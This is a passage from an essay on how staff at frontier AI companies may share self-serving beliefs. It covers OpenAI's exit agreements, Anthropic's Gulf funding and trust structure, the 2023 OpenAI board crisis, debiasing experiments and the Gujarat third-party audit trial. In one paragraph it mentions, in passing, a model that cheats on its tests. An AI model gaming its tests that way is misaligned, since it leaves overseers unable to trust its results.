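So she does best by doing what the others do. If all five accept the report, or all five deny it, nobody has a reason to switch, although each is 95 points worse off when they all deny it. The same report could therefore end the plan in one company and have no effect in another with equally clever staff.

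Under Bénabou's central condition, a group can get stuck either facing the report or denying it only if the harm that others would do to a member by continuing with a bad plan is greater than the product of the chance that the plan is bad and the difference between a good and a bad outcome. In this example, the harm is 80 points and 20% of the 200-point difference is 40, so the condition holds. The pleasure of looking forward must also be between about 21% and 30% of the outcome here. Below that range everybody faces the report, and above it everybody denies it.

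Shared optimism can be harmless or useful. If a report shows only that a plan will be less profitable than hoped, an employee who reads it still benefits from her colleagues' enthusiasm, which makes the bad news easier for her to accept. Bénabou calls this group morale, and it often gets a new company started. The same optimism becomes dangerous once the company's work could go very badly wrong.

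Denial spreads more easily when people's fortunes are closely tied and they can't easily leave. Shares they can't sell have this effect, and in the model so does caring about one another or about the group. Leaders matter most, because their decisions affect the staff much more than any one employee's decisions affect the leaders. Even if a founder puts no pressure on anyone, her staff have more to gain from denying a problem when she denies it, and they can face it more easily when she does.

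This is a theory, and Bénabou noted that nobody had formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm, but he cites some suggestive cases. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its shares. They could have moved their money at nearly any point, but most never did. He also describes a study by Ing-Haw Cheng and colleagues, which found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 crash were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. The managers would hardly have bought then if they had known a crash was coming, so they had apparently convinced themselves that it wasn't.

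### What software workers feel able to object to

Employees may also see a problem clearly and keep quiet about it. In 2022, Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns they had had about software they were asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them (*It's about power*, 2023). They had been coding for 17 years on average. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

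People's success in raising concerns depended largely on how much of the business they were questioning. One engineer reported a suspected fault in simulations of construction cranes. His company welcomed the report, investigated and found a data-entry error. The same engineer objected that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny some people insurance. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another interviewee worked for a payday lender and thought the whole business was wrong. He expected the founders to reply, "Alright, leave, I guess," so he saw no point in telling them.

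An AI company can fix a fault in its model more easily than it can answer an objection to its power. A researcher who finds that a model cheats on its tests has found a bug, and her colleagues will probably thank her. If she thinks that nobody should control such a model on the company's terms, no change to the code will satisfy her. The company welcomes nearly all the criticism its employees have, so they can honestly describe it as very open to criticism even though they rarely hear anyone question its power.

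Such an objection is also hard to express in numbers. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that common practices in AI ethics give authority to whatever people can quantify and make complaints based on personal experience seem less legitimate. A researcher can chart a cheating rate but has no similar measure of whether the founder has too many votes.

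Money and visas affected what people felt able to do. Widder and colleagues' respondents mentioned having families to support and fearing bad references. One said that Indians on H-1B work visas who lose a job have very little time to find another before they must leave the United States. Respondents with savings found it easier to act, and one no longer needed the pay because he had received life insurance money after his father's death.

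Some respondents also found it harder to object because the boss was nice or the owners had tried to bond with them. One interviewee said working remotely made it easier to object because he cared less about his manager's opinion. Employees at a friendly company with a strong sense of common purpose may therefore voice less criticism than those at a colder one, although other respondents said trust and a common goal made it easier to speak up.

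Refusing sometimes worked. A man working on hospital software refused to put patients at risk with a rushed update and told his manager to write him up or fire him, and the managers reconsidered. When others quit, some clients cancelled the project, while some companies hired a replacement.

These people volunteered for a survey about ethical concerns, so their answers can't show how common such concerns are. Only one of the 21 interviewees was working for a large technology company at the time. Frontier researchers are richer and harder to replace than most of the interviewees, and presumably have more leverage. A larger survey suggests that misgivings are common in the profession. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a study of 421 developers, more than half of whom had felt regret about the social impact of a project at the company where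 they still worked.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it for the rest of their lives. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's finding that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. People who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned. According to Gizmodo, some had only a week to decide, and most signed. A California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called a threat to take back such shares "egregious and unusual".

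Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that the provision should never have existed, and that he "did not know this was happening and i should have". Gizmodo reports, however, that Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed some of the leaked documents containing the provisions. Executives sign many things they haven't read closely, so a signature doesn't prove that Altman knew. But these terms protected the company's reputation, so its leaders had little reason to look for problems with them.

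OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of the report. On May 23, it told former employees that it would not cancel their earned shares whether or not they had signed, and Kwon apologised. It also released them from the ban on criticism, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

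Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* reports that Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, said that refusing had cost him quite a bit of money. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that it never took anyone's shares, though he may have meant money he expected to lose. Either way, he and everyone who signed had to decide while the threat was still in place.

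The agreements probably also affected the people who stayed. Suppose ten researchers leave in a year, six of them because they no longer trust the company, and all ten sign. Their former colleagues hear no complaints and may conclude that people leave for ordinary reasons. Someone who knew about the agreements would discount that silence, but people who had signed couldn't say that the agreements existed. So the remaining staff could have reasoned well and still trusted OpenAI too much, because they didn't know that some of the evidence was missing.

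### Amodei's message about Gulf money

In July 2025, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Anthropic had previously avoided money from authoritarian governments, according to The American Bazaar. WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes it. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that without this capital it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He admitted that the decision would "enrich dictators" and said he wasn't thrilled about it.

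Amodei had earlier argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly so that authoritarians can't overpower them. He could hold that view and still take the money, because a purely financial investor gets a share of the profits but no say in how the company trains or sells its models, and the same money might otherwise go to a less careful rival. He was also open with his staff about the main objection, which someone trying to mislead them would have been more likely to leave out.

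The weak point in his argument is that he compared the decision with a principle so strict that hardly any company could follow it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle to run a business on, which is true. But it would have been harder to dismiss the more modest principle that Anthropic shouldn't come to depend on governments it wants to keep away from powerful AI. An investor with no votes can still have influence if the company expects to need more of his money next year.

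The message also took for granted that Anthropic should stay at the frontier. If only frontier companies have any influence, almost any source of money can seem justified, and the argument gets stronger as AI gets more expensive. An employee who disagreed could easily have questioned the terms of the investment, but to reject the reasoning behind it, she would have had to question the company's whole strategy, much like the man at the payday lender.

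It is unclear whether the message persuaded Anthropic's staff. Somebody passed it to WIRED, but that person may have been objecting, gossiping or hoping to show how candid the company was.

### Employees who worry in public

Frontier developers employ many people who say alarming things about AI under their own names, which is hard to reconcile with simple groupthink. Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote in his resignation post on September 7, 2026, that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Two people still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with part of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence,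 meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

These people acknowledge the danger. Hubinger's estimate is, if anything, higher than those of researchers in general. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. If Marks is right about senior staff, Bénabou's model would also predict that their realism spreads to the staff below them.

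People can fear AI and still believe that their own company should build it. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival will act as responsibly. Marks gave a similar explanation for why companies keep building, and also cited commercial pressure. For people who reason this way, more fear may strengthen the belief, because a more dangerous technology seems to need a more careful developer.

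*Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, shows the same combination. It warns that AI may soon advance faster than anyone can understand or control, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it down. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down now (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and their companies endorsed it, so signing took much less courage than refusing an exit agreement.

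The letter is still valuable because it states publicly that competition stops companies from slowing down by themselves, which makes it harder for them to argue later that outsiders should leave the matter to them. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, without waiting for the government. But the letter's only request is to the government, and it doesn't address who should control the companies.

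Employees have also supported a competitor against their own company's interests. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, many OpenAI employees signed open letters backing Anthropic's limits on how the military could use AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei nevertheless called OpenAI's staff gullible in a leaked internal memo. He apologised for its tone, saying he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements and that it didn't reflect his considered views. Janis lists dismissive views of outsiders as a symptom of groupthink, but a memo written in anger is poor evidence of what a whole company thinks.

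Technology workers also have a record of organised dissent. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes 150 collective actions, including several successful campaigns. Staff can use their collective power to support a leader too, as most OpenAI employees did when the board dismissed Altman in 2023.

Some people join or stay at a company because they disagree with it and hope to change it from within. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees suggested rising into management and then pushing for different ideas, but thought anyone who tried would have to compromise those ideals "quite heavily" on the way up. A safety researcher who stays for this reason may well achieve more than one who resigns. But each year she has more shares and friends at the company, and a longer career there to justify. She could decide in advance what would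 make her leave, and tell someone outside the company.

Criticism of how a company uses its power seems to come more often from employees who are leaving than from those who stay. When Gretchen Krueger left OpenAI in 2024, she called for better decision-making, accountability and transparency there. Hubinger is an exception, since he said Anthropic has no plan and still works there. This pattern could be because current employees are afraid to criticize the company, because they have persuaded themselves that it uses its power well, or because those who disagree about power leave.

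### A survey that could tell these apart

A survey could separate these explanations by comparing employees with equally expert outsiders, much as Cheng and colleagues compared mortgage managers with lawyers and analysts. Good comparison groups would be academics in the same field, staff at rival companies, and people who turned down a job offer from the company. The survey would have to ask about power as well as danger, for example how likely the company is to misuse its influence over users, or to accept an outside body that could remove its chief executive.

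Finding that employees trust their company more than outsiders do would not be enough to show bias, because employees may know more and people who trust a company are more likely to join it. To separate bias from knowledge, the survey could ask everyone to forecast things that will become clear within a year, such as whether the company will keep ten specific promises. Suppose employees expect it to keep nine and outsiders expect seven. If it keeps nine, the employees probably knew more. If it keeps six, both groups were too optimistic, but employees were much further off. A single company could break promises because of bad luck, so the same error would have to appear at several companies.

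To separate the effects of working at a company from the effects of who joins it, researchers would have to survey the same people before they start and again two years later. If their trust is already high before they start and doesn't change, recruitment explains most of the agreement. If it rises, and rises most among those with the most unsold shares, that would be evidence that the job and the pay affect what they believe. Researchers would also have to keep surveying people who leave, or the average would rise just because doubters had gone.

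If fear were keeping employees quiet, they would criticise their company's power in an anonymous survey but not under their own names. If they trusted the company just as much in private, and their forecasts kept erring in its favour, motivated reasoning would be a better explanation than fear. If they judged their company more harshly than outsiders did and made more accurate forecasts, that would be good evidence against a shared bias.

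## Which checks on biased judgment have worked in experiments

A survey could show that a company's staff share a bias, but it wouldn't correct the bias. Psychologists and economists have tested several remedies. The mildest involve asking people to think differently about their own case, and the strongest involve giving part of the judgment to someone with less to gain from the answer.

### Arguing against oneself

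Warning people about bias doesn't seem to help, because they expect it only in others. In a 1997 experiment, Babcock and colleagues tried a more specific instruction. They had 49 pairs of business students negotiate over a motorcycle accident, with part of a course grade at stake. In 23 pairs, both students first read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then wrote down the weaknesses in theirs.

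Only one of those 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 pairs who had no such instruction. The average gap between the two sides' guesses about the judge's award was $4,676, compared with $21,783 without the instruction, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The instructed pairs also settled sooner and paid half as much in legal fees.

Listing the weaknesses in their own case may help people where a warning about bias fails, because listing gives them something to look for. A student who can't see her own bias can probably still find weaknesses in her case. Babcock and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people became less overconfident after listing arguments against their own predictions.

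The founder could do the same before she answers her board by writing down the best reasons to give up her controlling vote. But the students had good reasons to be honest. A judge had already ruled on the case, so a biased guess could cost them, and nobody on the other side would see the list. No judge will rule on whether the founder should keep her vote, so she could leave out the most important reason and never find out. If she had to show the list to her board, she would also have a reason to keep it weak.

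### Having to explain a decision

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who reviewed the research on accountability with Jennifer Lerner in 1999, told Government Executive (2017) that most ways of making people justify their decisions to others don't improve judgment. Accountability helps when people respect their audience, don't know what the audience thinks, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. They also need to know before they decide that they will have to justify the decision.

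Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, distinguish three ways people respond to having to explain themselves, which suggest why these conditions matter. Someone who knows what her audience thinks and has no position to defend can agree with them. If she doesn't know what they think, she has to prepare for objections from several directions, so she considers more objections. If she has already committed herself to a position, she puts her effort into defending it.

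Accountability may also work differently in companies than in laboratories. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, with real staff from several ad agencies. Having to answer for their decisions could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

If the founder has to justify herself at a board meeting, she will probably get better at defending her position rather than reconsider it. She knows what the directors want, because they have asked her to convert her shares, and she has already told them that the company is safer with her in control. She might have thought more openly if, before taking a position or reading her lawyers' report, she had agreed to explain her decision to three people someone else would choose. This remedy has to come early, but most heads of frontier developers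 have been defending their positions in public for years.

### Choosing without knowing one's place

The philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1971 that people would choose fair principles for society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they would have in it. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, turned this idea into an exercise. Participants considering a dilemma imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the people affected, and chose what they would selfishly want. When they then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, they were more likely to favour the option that did the most good overall. The exercise had the same effect on a real decision about which of two charities to support.

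The exercise also involves thinking about probabilities and other people's perspectives, which alone might have changed participants' answers. To test this, the experimenters used a dilemma in which a self-driving car must kill either its one passenger or nine pedestrians. Some participants imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, which is impartial because ten people are at risk, and others imagined a 9 in 10 chance. Those with the impartial odds were more willing to have the car save the pedestrians.

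In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) tested the exercise on people with a stake in the answer. In their scenario, a hospital has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old patient arrived moments before a 25-year-old, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. A person who is equally likely to be either patient can expect 7.5 more years of life if the older one gets it and 27.5 if the younger one does. The table shows how many participants thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient.

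| Participant's age | Without the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31 to 59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The exercise removed the difference between young and old, but the result for the oldest group rests on only 37 people who did the exercise and passed the comprehension checks. Including those who failed the checks lowers that group's figure from 62% to 55%. The choice was also hypothetical, and the exercise favours whichever option saves the most years of life. It may therefore have persuaded some older people that saving the most years is right, instead of correcting a bias.

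The founder could ask what she would want if she were equally likely to be anyone her company affects. With a billion users, she would almost certainly not be the founder. However, she would be ignoring only her position while keeping her beliefs. If she thinks she is the safest person to run the company, she will conclude that a randomly chosen user would want her in charge too.

A stricter version would also hide which founder she is. Suppose five founders each believe they are the safest, and she has to choose one rule about control for all of them before learning which one she will be. She would have to rely on what she believes about founders in general instead of her estimate of her own carefulness. The ventilator experiment did not test anything like this, so it is unclear how much it would change her mind.

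### Admitting the conflict

Another common remedy is disclosure, in which people with a conflict of interest keep giving advice but tell their listeners what they stand to gain. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can make the advice worse.

In their experiment, 147 students took the role of either adviser or estimator. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested what each was worth. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and earned more the closer they came to the true value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers had this conflict of interest saw a note about it, printed in large type.

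The advisers also recorded privately what they thought each jar was worth. Cain's dissertation reports that advisers with a hidden conflict suggested an average of $3.32 more than their private estimates. When the note disclosed the conflict, they suggested $7.10 more. Estimators who saw the note moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4. They were less accurate than estimators who didn't know about the conflict and earned $1.25 a round compared with $1.59, although the difference in earnings was only borderline statistically significant.

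The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount what they said. They may also have felt free to mislead people who had been warned, a form of moral licensing. Since moral licensing has replicated poorly in other studies, the first explanation may be better. Advisers who gained from high guesses also privately thought the jars were worth slightly more than other advisers did. That could be chance, or they may have partly persuaded themselves.

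Nearly everyone underestimated the jars' contents, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), including one in which participants estimated house prices from detailed information. Sunita Sah repeated that experiment in 2019 and again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict, but she found little or no effect on the people they advised. Disclosure therefore seems more likely to worsen the advice than to harm the people who receive it.

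In other experiments, disclosure has reduced bias, for example when listeners could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. The advisers knew a narrow range that contained the right answer, so any advice outside it was plainly a lie. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the reply is a good one, because when a founder says that her company is safer with her in control, nobody can look up the right answer.

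*Preventing Disclosure-Induced Moral Licensing* (2023) reports an experiment with practising board members, which suggests that more transparency can make them feel free to make more biased decisions.

Disclosure seems more useful when people can avoid the conflict of interest altogether. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments, with real money at stake, in which disclosure could help when advisers had that option, presumably because some would rather give up a conflict than announce it. A founder can't avoid having an interest in her own company, but she could avoid some other conflicts, such as owning shares in a firm that tests the company's models.

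### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All these remedies leave the judgment with someone who has an interest in the answer. A company can instead bring in an outside checker, but the checker may have an interest too, because in most audit markets the company chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the company neither chooses nor pays the auditor.

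The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required heavily polluting plants to file a yearly audit, for which an auditor measured their pollution in three seasons. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports.

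Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system that ran for two years, and the others kept the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a plant could not replace its auditor. Auditors were paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever they reported.

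Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the originals. If each reading had an independent 20% chance of this repeat measurement, called a back-check, an auditor who invented ten readings would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them back-checked.

In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

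### What changed in Gujarat

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the plants still under the old system, to see how honestly its auditors reported. The auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the repeat readings found 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

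The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, which would leave roughly 5% of readings falsely reported as within the limit. Auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants under the new one. This is strong evidence that the improvement came from the auditors' incentives. If it had come from recruiting more honest auditors, these firms would have reported the same way under both systems.

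Plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the effect comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

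The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations much more harshly, which gave those plants the most to fear from an honest audit. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure notices or orders to cut off a plant's power, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

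The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and with more time the plants or auditors might have learned to collude with the colleges.

### Four features of an effective check

The trial changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. It gave the regulator more accurate reports on which to base penalties for pollution, but didn't change the penalties themselves.

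| Feature | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The plant | A random draw |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A common pool, at a flat rate |
| Whether anyone checks the checker | Very rarely | Colleges repeat 20% of readings |
| Whether findings have consequences | Severe penalties, but unreliable audits | The same penalties, with more accurate audits |

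The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But the changes probably depend on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, an auditor would have profited from a reputation for leniency even with occasional back-checks. If the pool had paid more without any back-checks, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. If the regulator had never punished anyone, accurate reports would have given plants no reason to clean up.

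Some separate evidence supports individual features of the new system. The pollution that auditors reported under it jumped at the start of the second year, when their pay began to depend on accuracy. Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also started back-checking plants under the old system, and auditors who had recently faced a back-check at those plants became more accurate there.

Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business to lose.

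None of this required the plants' owners to judge themselves more fairly. They could still believe that their pollution was harmless, but that belief no longer affected what the regulator read. If the four features worked equally well for AI companies, a founder's opinion of her own trustworthiness would matter much less.

### Measuring pollution and measuring power

The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. The auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and procedures to measure the same pollutants at the same places, and the law set a limit for each pollutant. If an auditor reported 140 milligrams of dust per cubic metre and a college found 300 a week later, there was reason to doubt the auditor's report.

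There is no agreed way to measure a company's power, and no law defines how much is too much. Two honest experts could therefore disagree about whether a company has too much influence over its users, so a conflicting second opinion would not show whether the first expert was biased.

Many of the Gujarat auditors must also have known that their readings were false, so the trial is better evidence about stopping dishonesty than stopping motivated reasoning. Independence should help with both, because someone whose fee doesn't depend on the answer has less reason to want a particular one. But an evaluator of AI companies could still hope for a job at one of them, or admire its founder, even if her fee came from a common pool.

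Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in the trial each year, which was plenty to draw from at random, but there are only a few frontier developers and probably not many people who could assess them. If 20% of assessments were back-checked, an evaluator who assessed two companies a year would have only a 36% chance of facing a back-check that year, so somebody would have to repeat most of the assessments to deter careless or biased ones. The Gujarat regulator could also shut a plant down, and in the year before the trial it had cut off power or water to about one in ten of the plants that later filed audits.

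Some parts of a company's power are measurable. A checker could count the founder's votes, test whether an assistant describes its maker more favourably than its rivals, or record how many months a company uses a model before selling it, and a second checker could repeat each measurement. The company might then behave well on whatever the checkers measured and less well elsewhere. Similarly, the Gujarat plants knew when their auditors were coming and could have run their filters harder that day.

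Whether a company should have so much power in the first place would still be a matter of judgment. But the company could let outsiders choose and pay the people who make that judgment, and agree in advance to act on their answer. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did much of this when it asked a board of residents to review the riskier DNA research.

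## Checks on AI developers and how well they work

Frontier developers face checks including boards, trustees, external evaluators and new laws, and some have promised to restrain themselves. The Gujarat trial suggests asking who chooses each checker, who pays them, what they can see and what they can stop.

### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's board in 2023 had more formal power over its chief executive than most boards do. A nonprofit controlled the business, so the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of making AGI benefit humanity, not to investors. The directors included Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, along with three outsiders who held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

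On Friday, November 17, 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave hardly any details. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, heard the news only shortly before the public did.

Microsoft and other investors had no votes on the board, but they spent the weekend pressing the directors to bring Altman back. The staff also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a deal that would let them sell shares at a price valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal looked unlikely to go ahead without him. Talks failed on Sunday night, and the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft announced that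 it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team, and it was ready to hire their colleagues as well.

On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. By late Tuesday the two sides had a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury Secretary. The other directors left, and Altman at first had no board seat.

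The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of worries about safety or finances. It also found that the old directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct didn't require them to remove him. The new board then returned Altman to the board. That spring, Toner said Altman had withheld information from the directors for years, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

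If Toner is right, the directors' main weakness was that they relied on the chief executive to tell them what he was doing. They had the legal power to stop him and used it, but the company's value was in its staff, who could leave together and had somewhere to go. Brockman and Sutskever had warned in 2017 that the threat of resignations would restrain a leader less as the company grew. In 2023, the threat was still strong, but the staff used it to bring their leader back.

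The share sale gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back, but the letter is weak evidence that they reasoned badly. The directors had removed a popular chief executive without explaining why, so someone with no shares might also have signed. The directors could have made their decision harder to reverse by preparing a full explanation and finding a successor whom the staff would accept, though Microsoft's job offer would still have been difficult to match.

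### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

In December 2024, OpenAI's new board proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, are responsible for protecting charitable assets and could have sued to block the plan. After discussions with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. That October, the two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, agreed not to oppose a revised plan if OpenAI met conditions they had set.

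Under that plan, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, these directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt the release of a model. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

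Voters elect both attorneys general and taxpayers pay them, so OpenAI has no say in who they are or what they earn. They also got the nonprofit to keep a power that its board had been planning to give up. But their leverage was greatest before they agreed to the plan. To enforce the conditions now, they have to notice a breach and be willing to sue over it.

The foundation is less independent. At first, all its directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they would have been supervising themselves. Delaware gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who weren't on the company's board. The foundation also received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth around $130 billion. If its safety committee halts a profitable release, the foundation's wealth will probably fall. Its directors can't keep that money for themselves, but they may care a great deal about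 the medical research and other charitable work it could fund. Caring about that work also gives them a reason to want the release to be safe.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic gives some of this power to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. They hold a special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. The share carries no economic rights, so they can't sell it for a profit.

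The same filing created a new share for Anthropic's seven founders. It also has no economic rights, but it carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explains that selling more ordinary shares to the public doesn't reduce the 50.1%. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

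Anthropic's founders control most shareholder votes, but the trustees can choose most of the directors. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so if they thought Anthropic was launching models recklessly, they would have to appoint directors willing to stop it and rely on those directors to find out what was going on.

That power is useful only if the trustees use it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the blogger loops, lists the seven board seats as they stood in early October, before the sale. Dario and Daniela Amodei held two, a director elected by investors held one, and the trust was entitled to fill four but had left one vacant. The trust's directors therefore had three of the six votes, which was not a majority. If the other three had opposed them, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken the tie.

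It is also unclear how secure the trust is. The trustees choose their own successors, so the founders can't simply replace them. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. In the company's earlier charter, loops found no way to override the trust without its consent, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust's own agreement, which isn't public. If Mowshowitz is right, a dispute at Anthropic could go much like OpenAI's in 2023, when staff with shares at stake decided the outcome.

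The founders' new share is also relevant to the claim that developers will hold their power only temporarily. Ten months before the sale, Amodei wrote that people in his position should be willing to give up their power. The new share instead guarantees the founders a majority in general votes even if they own little of the company. The founders can reasonably reply that investors in the sale might otherwise have outvoted them and pressed for faster launches. According to Mowshowitz, the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so their control will end, but no date is set and the founders largely decide when to leave.

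### METR tests Anthropic's account of itself

Directors and trustees mostly depend on what a company tells them, but an external evaluator can compare that with the evidence. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, did this for Anthropic's claim about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This was one of Anthropic's most consequential claims, because a company whose models help build better models could pull far ahead of anyone trying to supervise it.

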